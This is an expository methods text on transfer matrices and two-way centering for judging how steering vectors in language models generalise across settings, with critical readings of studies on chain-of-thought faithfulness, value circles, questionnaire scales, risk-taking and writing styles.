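A transfer matrix has a row for each setting where a researcher built a vector and a column for each setting where the researcher tested the vectors. The entry T[i, j] is the average effect of setting i's vector on setting j's items. The diagonal entries, where i equals j, show how well each vector works in its own setting. Here is an invented matrix for three settings.

| Vector built on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Row mean |
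|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | −1 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Column mean | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

C's vector seems to work four times as well on A as on C. But every vector does well on A, and none does well on C. Two-way centering removes such general differences between vectors and between targets. The researcher subtracts the row mean and the column mean from each entry, then adds the overall mean, which would otherwise be subtracted twice:

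R[i, j] = T[i, j] − (mean of row i) − (mean of column j) + (overall mean)

For C's vector on C this gives 1 − 2 − 0 + 3 = 2, and for C's vector on A it gives 4 − 2 − 6 + 3 = −1. Every entry on the diagonal becomes 2 and every other entry becomes −1, so each vector has an advantage on its own setting that was hard to see in the raw numbers. Differences between targets account for 69 per cent of the variation among the nine entries, the particular pairings of vector and target for 23 per cent, and differences between vectors for 8 per cent.

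If the rows had been (7, 4, 1), (6, 3, 0) and (5, 2, −1), all the means would have been the same, but every centred entry would have been zero. The three vectors would then have differed only in strength, and the poor results on C would have been due to C's items.

Centering has a weakness, however. It treats the strength of a vector and the sensitivity of a target as quantities that add, whereas in a linear model they multiply. Suppose that all settings share one direction, that vector i contains an amount sᵢ of it, and that setting j responds to it with sensitivity cⱼ. The effect is then sᵢcⱼ, and centering leaves

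R[i, j] = (sᵢ − s̄)(cⱼ − c̄)

where bars denote averages. A strong vector on a sensitive target therefore appears to have a special affinity for it, even though only one direction exists. Comparing whole rows avoids this mistake, because a single shared direction makes every row a multiple of every other.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations of unreliable steering lead to different matrices, although some of the differences are small.

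| Explanation | Expected matrix |
|---|---|
| One shared direction, which some vectors capture badly | Rows are multiples of one another, and a poor vector is weak in every column |
| Directions that differ between topics or items | Vectors work at home and on similar settings, and much less elsewhere |
| Amplified answer preferences | Rows are multiples of one another, with signs that depend on what the unsteered model prefers |
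| A curved representation | Effects shrink with distance along the curve and reverse beyond a quarter turn |

The prediction for answer preferences follows from the earlier formula, in which a vector is proportional to 2f − 1 when the model favours the positive answer on a share f of the items. The effect of vector i on target j is then proportional to (2fᵢ − 1)(2fⱼ − 1). If f is 0.7 in one dataset and 0.3 in another, the two factors are 0.4 and −0.4. Each vector then steers its own dataset in the intended direction (the product is 0.16) and the other dataset in the opposite direction (−0.16).

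A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another is therefore consistent with both a shared direction and amplified preferences. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher also needs to know how the model answered before steering. Under any of these explanations, every vector can have little effect in a given setting, so a weak column alone does not favour one of them.

### Admitting to the use of a hint

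The best example of targets determining transfer is *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. It studies whether a model's written reasoning mentions a cue in the prompt, rather than emotion or belief. The researchers gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. The cue was either a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a hint about how to exploit the grading, or an unethical insider tip. Another language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the cue. The main vectors were differences of means between reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that did not.

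This gave two matrices for each model. One crossed the four cues on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other used only the professor's opinion cue and crossed GPQA with two broader question sets, BBH and MMLU.

Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B. When each vector was tested on the dataset it was built from, mentions of the professor rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Vectors from other settings had much the same effect on a given target as the target's own vector. Across all pairings of a vector with a new target in the three models, the vector's effect correlated with that of the target's own vector at 0.87 for cues and 0.97 for datasets, but with its effect in its original setting at only 0.11 and 0.22. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built on BBH and MMLU had no effect on their own datasets but a small positive effect on GPQA.

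The contrast between the two low correlations and the values of 0.87 and 0.97 is strong evidence that the target matters more than the source, but the low correlations don't directly measure the source's influence. Off the diagonal, the source and target are always different settings, so within one model their home effects correlate at exactly −1/(k − 1), where k is the number of settings. If only the target mattered, the correlation with the source would therefore be −0.5 for three datasets, not zero. Pooling three models that differ in overall responsiveness raises this correlation.

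Shared noise could have inflated the high correlations, because the researchers measured a target's response to its own vector and to other vectors on the same questions, against the same unsteered answers. If the unsteered model happened to mention the cue unusually rarely on those questions, both responses would look too large. They therefore split each target's questions into random halves, measured the response to its own vector on one half and to other vectors on the other, and repeated this 500 times. With this split, the correlation was 0.41 for cues and 0.75 for datasets.

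Some of this drop comes from the smaller samples, since noisy measurements correlate weakly even when the true values match. The standard correction is

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

where reliability is the correlation of a measure with itself across the two halves. If both reliabilities were 0.41, for example, an observed correlation of 0.41 would be corrected to 1. The actual reliabilities were about as low as the observed correlations, so the corrected values were consistent with 1. For the cues this is only weak support, because the true differences between cues were small compared with the noise.

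The researchers also chose a layer for each vector based on how well a probe worked there. For the professor's opinion in Gemma-3 12B, this was layer 3 for BBH, 10 for MMLU and 15 for GPQA. The choice of layer could explain why the vectors' effects on their own benchmarks differ, but it can hardly explain why vectors from three such different depths had similar effects on the same target.

### Similar effects from different directions

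The researchers also built vectors in three other ways. One used template answers in place of the model's own reasoning, and two used gradient descent to find a vector that made chosen texts likely. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors from all four methods raised mentions of the professor on MMLU by 24 to 28 percentage points.

Yet the vectors did not all point the same way. The researchers compared their directions for the professor's opinion on GPQA at a single layer. The two difference-of-means vectors had a cosine of 0.80 with each other, but both were almost exactly perpendicular to the optimised ones. Perpendicular vectors can still affect the same item if its sensitivity overlaps with both. For example, if the sensitivity is (1, 1), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have an effect of 1.

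Another explanation is that almost any steering vector, even a random one, might make the model mention the cue. The comparison does not rule this out, because none of the four methods produced a random vector. Steering strength also made little difference to the gain on MMLU, which was 28 points at a strength of 2.5, 26 at 5 and 28 at 7.5. If the vector carried a tendency to mention cues, stronger steering should have increased the gain, unless the effect had already reached its limit at the lowest strength.

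On MMLU, steering added a mention of the professor to 29 per cent of answers and removed one from only 3 per cent. An undirected disturbance would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided change, although steering that only made the reasoning more thorough could. On GPQA, steering added a mention to 22 per cent of answers and removed one from 16 per cent. The small average gain there doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction, much as questionnaire averages don't show which items are anti-steerable.

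These counts are also evidence against amplification. On MMLU, 38 per cent of the unsteered answers did not mention the professor, and steering made about three-quarters of those mention the professor. If the vector had only strengthened what the model already tended to do, most of them should have stayed the same. Greater reliance on the hint does not explain the change either, since the model chose the hinted option in 35 per cent of cases with steering and 32 per cent without.

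Vectors worked no better on the cues they were built from than on other cues, which is difficult to explain if each cue has its own direction. But all the settings were multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, so they may be too alike to test the stronger claims about item dependence. Tan and colleagues had also found moderate transfer when they changed only the prompt around a question.

### Twenty values on a circle

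In the study of hints, all rows and columns concerned the same attribute, so a good vector should have worked in every cell. Other studies use matrices in which each row is a different attribute. In those, a good vector should work for some attributes but not others, and identical rows would mean that the vectors carry nothing specific to their attributes.

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) used Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges 20 values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring for one's own group and concern for all people, are compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as independent thought and conformity, tend to conflict. Neighbours are 18 degrees apart, so the theoretical similarity of two values k steps apart is cos(18k°).

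The researchers built a vector for each value and measured how much it raised the share of answers that reflected each of the other 19. They then applied two-way centering and averaged

R[i, j] · cos(18k°)

over all 380 pairs. The result is positive if vectors help neighbouring values and hurt opposite ones by more than the general strength of the vectors and ease of the targets would predict.

Centering was particularly necessary here because, in most of the data, people wrote the answers that reflected a value and a language model wrote the neutral ones. A vector that merely favoured human prose would raise the scores for every value. Centering would remove that effect because it would appear in the row and column means.

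The experiment compared four methods that derive vectors from differences between activations, including CAA, with three that optimise a vector until the model gives the desired answers. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, CAA raised the share of intended answers at home by 11.7 percentage points, and the three optimisation-based methods raised it by 5.5 to 9.6. The methods differed more in how their effects transferred. The researchers averaged the centred effects at each distance around the circle and scored how consistently they fell as distance grew, with 1 meaning a perfectly steady decline. The four activation-based methods scored 0.33 to 0.83, and the optimisation-based methods scored 0.08 to 0.20. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activation-based methods scored 0.43 to 0.99 and the optimisation-based methods scored below zero.

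In Qwen, vectors with similar effects on their original items transferred differently to the same targets, so transfer must depend partly on the vector. The Llama comparison is less clear because three of the four activation-based methods were also two to three times as strong on their original items as the optimised ones. Across both models and all seven methods, the transfer score correlated at 0.84 with how well the vectors' cosines matched the circle, and at 0.78 with the vectors' effect on their original items. With only 14 data points, this is weak evidence that geometry predicts transfer better than strength does.

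The scores for a steady decline also don't measure how large the decline is. Each average covers 20 to 40 pairs, so a very small tendency could give a score close to 1. Individual entries are noisy because the split left about 20 test questions per value, so one changed answer moves an entry by five points.

Overlapping data might have produced some of the circular pattern. One argument can express several values, so about 25,500 of the questions came from 9,324 arguments. Compatible values probably share arguments more often than incompatible ones. When Abootorabi and colleagues used a sample in which about half the arguments had only one label, the correlation between CAA's cosines and the circle fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama, but it remained well above the figures for the optimised methods. The researchers did not report transfer for this sample.

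If the circular pattern is real, 20 vectors spaced 18 degrees apart in one plane would have exactly these cosines, so the pattern does not require 20 unrelated directions. The earlier example of a curved attribute gave the same kind of pattern, because a push fitted at one angle had an effect at another angle equal to the cosine of the difference. A transfer matrix alone therefore can't distinguish many fixed directions in a plane from one attribute that bends around a circle.

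### Sixteen questionnaire scales

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of steering with how traits correlate in people. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires with 16 subscales, including empathic concern, negative affect, life satisfaction and loneliness. If a loneliness vector represents loneliness, steering with it should also lower life satisfaction, because the two are negatively correlated in people.

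They found directions in Llama 8B Instruct by two methods. For the regression method, they gave the model students' answers and fitted a linear predictor of each subscale score from the model's activations. For the contrastive method, they filled in all the questionnaires at random, set one subscale to its maximum or minimum, and took the difference between the mean activations for the two settings. They added each direction at the last token of the prompt and measured how the model's expected answers changed. After two-way centering, they compared the matrix of these changes with the correlations in the students' data.

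The regression directions gave a correlation of 0.28. To judge whether this could be chance, the researchers shuffled the order of the subscales 10,000 times and recalculated the correlation each time. About 0.9 per cent of random orders gave a correlation at least as high. For the contrastive directions, the correlation was 0.14, and about 22 per cent of random orders gave one at least as high.

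The difference in statistical significance between the two results does not show that the regression method is better. The researchers kept only the nine contrastive directions they could estimate reliably, so the contrastive comparison uses 36 pairs of subscales instead of 120, which makes a real correlation harder to detect. Even a correlation of 0.28 means the human pattern accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the centred effects. A separate run with the same model gave a weaker result, and Hsu and colleagues describe the steering as exploratory.

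A single shared direction could also produce a significant correlation. Suppose that every vector mainly makes the model's answers more or less cheerful. Let sᵢ be 1 for vectors of pleasant traits and −1 for vectors of unpleasant ones, and define cⱼ the same way for the target subscales, so that sᵢcⱼ is the sign of vector i's effect on subscale j. If each set has as many pleasant traits as unpleasant ones, centering leaves sᵢcⱼ unchanged. A vector for an unpleasant trait then raises loneliness and negative affect and lowers life satisfaction. This matches the pattern in people, although the model has only one direction for all three. To show that a vector carries loneliness in particular, a researcher would have to compare it with vectors for other unpleasant traits.

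### Talking about risk and taking risks

Sometimes a vector fails on a target that other vectors can move easily. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards or away from risk. They measured behaviour with two games in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward, at the risk of losing it. They measured self-report with a Big Five questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks.

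The researchers built vectors from four kinds of material and applied the same vectors to games and questionnaires. The table gives median effects in units of the standard deviation for random vectors. The researchers required an effect of at least 3.5 in the intended direction.

| Material for the vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risk) |
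| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles that do not mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the model's own choices passed the threshold for behaviour in all 16 combinations of method, model and game. Vectors from the two kinds of personal description passed the behaviour threshold in none of 40 combinations, although they passed the one for self-report in 31. Raising the steering strength up to eightfold did not make either kind of vector work reliably on both behaviour and self-report.

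The failed transfer here clearly doesn't come from the target item, because behaviour in the games responds strongly to vectors made from the model's choices. The descriptions of risk-takers must have failed to capture what controls that behaviour. The results also don't fit a single shared direction, which would give both kinds of vector the same ratio of effect on behaviour to effect on self-report. That ratio is about 23 for vectors from the model's choices and about one ninth for vectors from the descriptions.

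Instructions seem to affect both self-report and behaviour. But Kocielnik and colleagues found that after they removed directions for surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, only 32 per cent of the effect on behaviour remained. Some of those cues may be a legitimate part of risky play, since the instruction asks the model to turn over more cards. The evidence that self-report and behaviour are separate was much stronger. When they removed from a vector whatever it shared with vectors for the other outcome, the vector kept 92 to 102 per cent of its effect. When they combined one vector of each kind with opposite signs, the model reported more risk-taking while taking less, or the reverse, in 69 to 89 per cent of combinations.

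Vectors from the model's choices kept only 7 per cent of their effect when the researchers moved them from one game to the other, so they did not capture a general tendency to take risks either. One possible reason is that the card vector represents a favourable board, which has no direct counterpart in the balloon game. The researchers built that vector by comparing boards on which the model tended to turn over many cards with boards on which it turned over few, and those boards presumably differed in their odds and rewards.

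This is the best evidence among these studies that a direction can depend on the task. The model may also have no single attribute of risk-taking. In people, too, a general tendency explains only part of how willingness to take risks varies between domains. If so, a vector that seems to fail to transfer may be working correctly, because the two tasks involve different attributes that share a name.

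### Writing styles in summaries and emails

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* covers far more attributes but has no matrix. The researchers built vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, using answers to everyday questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength that produced the preference most strongly while keeping the text coherent.

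On prompts like those used to build the vectors, the most steerable traits in both models included bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. These traits affect a whole text or are already common in the models' writing. The least steerable traits included rhyme, screenplay format, conditional expressions and the style of a tweet.

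When the researchers applied the vectors to summaries and emails, the ranking changed. Steering toward second-person narrative and headers weakened considerably in both models, while steering toward tweet style became much stronger. The benchmark tested headers and tweet style on summaries of the same forum posts, so a general resistance to stylistic changes in summaries cannot explain both results. The task may suit one trait better than the other. A short summary already resembles a tweet, and might score higher on tweet style than an answer about coffee even without steering.

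The study's results cannot show whether the vectors or the targets caused the losses, because none of the vectors were built from summaries or emails. If a vector built from summaries produced headers in summaries, the original vector would be responsible for the loss there; otherwise, the target would be.

Some of the apparent transfer failure may come from how the researchers chose settings and scored the texts. They picked the best of many settings by testing each on five questions, so the best scores were probably partly luck and would have fallen on any new items. They also used a different judge and rating scale for the summaries and emails. A fairer test would use the same judge throughout and subtract the scores of unsteered texts from those of steered ones.

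### Columns for single items

All these studies average over many items, so vectors with similar averages may not work on the same items. Suppose two vectors each make 30 out of 100 answers mention a hint and remove a mention from 10 others, for an average effect of 20 percentage points. If both vectors failed on the same 10 items, those items are probably responsible. If they failed on different items, a better vector might have worked on all 20.

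Braun and colleagues compared seven kinds of vector, and the results were much more consistent across them for which datasets were hard to steer than for which items were. A dataset's difficulty may therefore come mostly from the target, while a particular item's failure may come partly from the vector.

A transfer matrix with one column per item would directly test whether failed transfer comes from the vector or the item. Its rows would be vectors for the same attribute from different topics and methods, with random vectors of equal length for comparison. An item on which every vector backfires may have the wrong answer key, or it may need a direction that none of the vectors contains. To tell these apart, researchers could add a vector built only from paraphrases of that item. If this vector also had no effect on the item, the other vectors' failure on it would not be a failure of transfer.
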